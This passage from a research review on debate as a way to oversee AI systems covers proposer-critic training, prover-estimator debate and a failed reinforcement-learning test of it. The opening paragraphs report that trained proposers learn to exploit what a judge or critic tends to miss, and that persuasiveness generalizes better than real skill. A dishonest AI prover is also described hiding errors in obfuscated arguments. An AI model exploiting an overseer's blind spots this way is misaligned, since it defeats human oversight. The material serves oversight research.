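One possible explanation, which Gould and colleagues also raise, is that the proposer was under much more pressure in training. Choosing among 50 solutions to one problem gives a proposer little chance to discover what a particular critic tends to miss, but over a long training run it can learn this and use it on every problem. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that such habits generalize easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that this is because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs different mathematics.

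Another possible explanation is noise. The best-of-N search averaged the judge's scores over 50 critiques of each solution, which made even an ordinary critic informative. In training, the judge usually sees only one critique of each solution before voting, so an unhelpful critique can decide the solution's reward. If noise is the main cause, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques from a frozen critic might work as well as training the critic.

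Neither side's evidence is strong. Gould and colleagues call their result inconclusive, and Kenton and colleagues mention theirs in one sentence about preliminary runs, with no figures. The two studies also used different critics, tasks and judges. A direct comparison would train the same proposer separately against a frozen critic and a learning one, until the proposer began to exploit one of them.

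### Prover-estimator debate

In all of these experiments, the critic attacks the solution as a whole. A critic that knows an argument must be wrong but cannot find the mistake has nothing useful to say, which is the obfuscated arguments problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed rules under which such a critic can still win:

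1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The players repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can check.

In an invented example, a false argument has ten steps, exactly one is faulty, and neither player can tell which. In the older recursive debate, the honest player had to identify the faulty step and would usually miss it. Here the estimator can give every step a 90% probability of being true. A step the prover picks at random is true 90% of the time, so the prover cannot gain on average by disputing any estimate. If the conclusion needs all ten steps to be true, ten estimates of 90% are not enough to establish it.

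Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a stable way to split its claim into smaller ones, meaning that small changes in their probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Otherwise, it loses even when it is right. They accept this because the rules provide no way to distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem.

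The proof describes what happens once each player has a good strategy, but it doesn't show that training will find one. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, tested this with reinforcement learning. The prover and estimator both started from Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and later experiments used models with three and eight billion parameters. The players debated *QuALITY* questions, and two larger commercial models stood in for the person who checks the final claim.

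Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every round of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth:

$$(p-y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the estimate, and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25. They updated the prover only every fifth round, rewarding it for exposing bad estimates and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers.

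Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's reward was mostly negative or close to zero, and its KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had hardly changed it. The larger models did no better. In one transcript, the prover split a claim into smaller claims that had little to do with it, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

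Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn from rewards, and argue that small models are not the whole cause. They are right that a good equilibrium is of little use if training cannot reach it, but their experiment is a weak test of whether it can. The main run had at most 100 rounds, and the prover received only about 20 updates. The debates were also short, and the commercial models' verdicts were noisy. Guan and Hou note that they never tested obfuscated arguments, because the players did not learn even the ordinary game.
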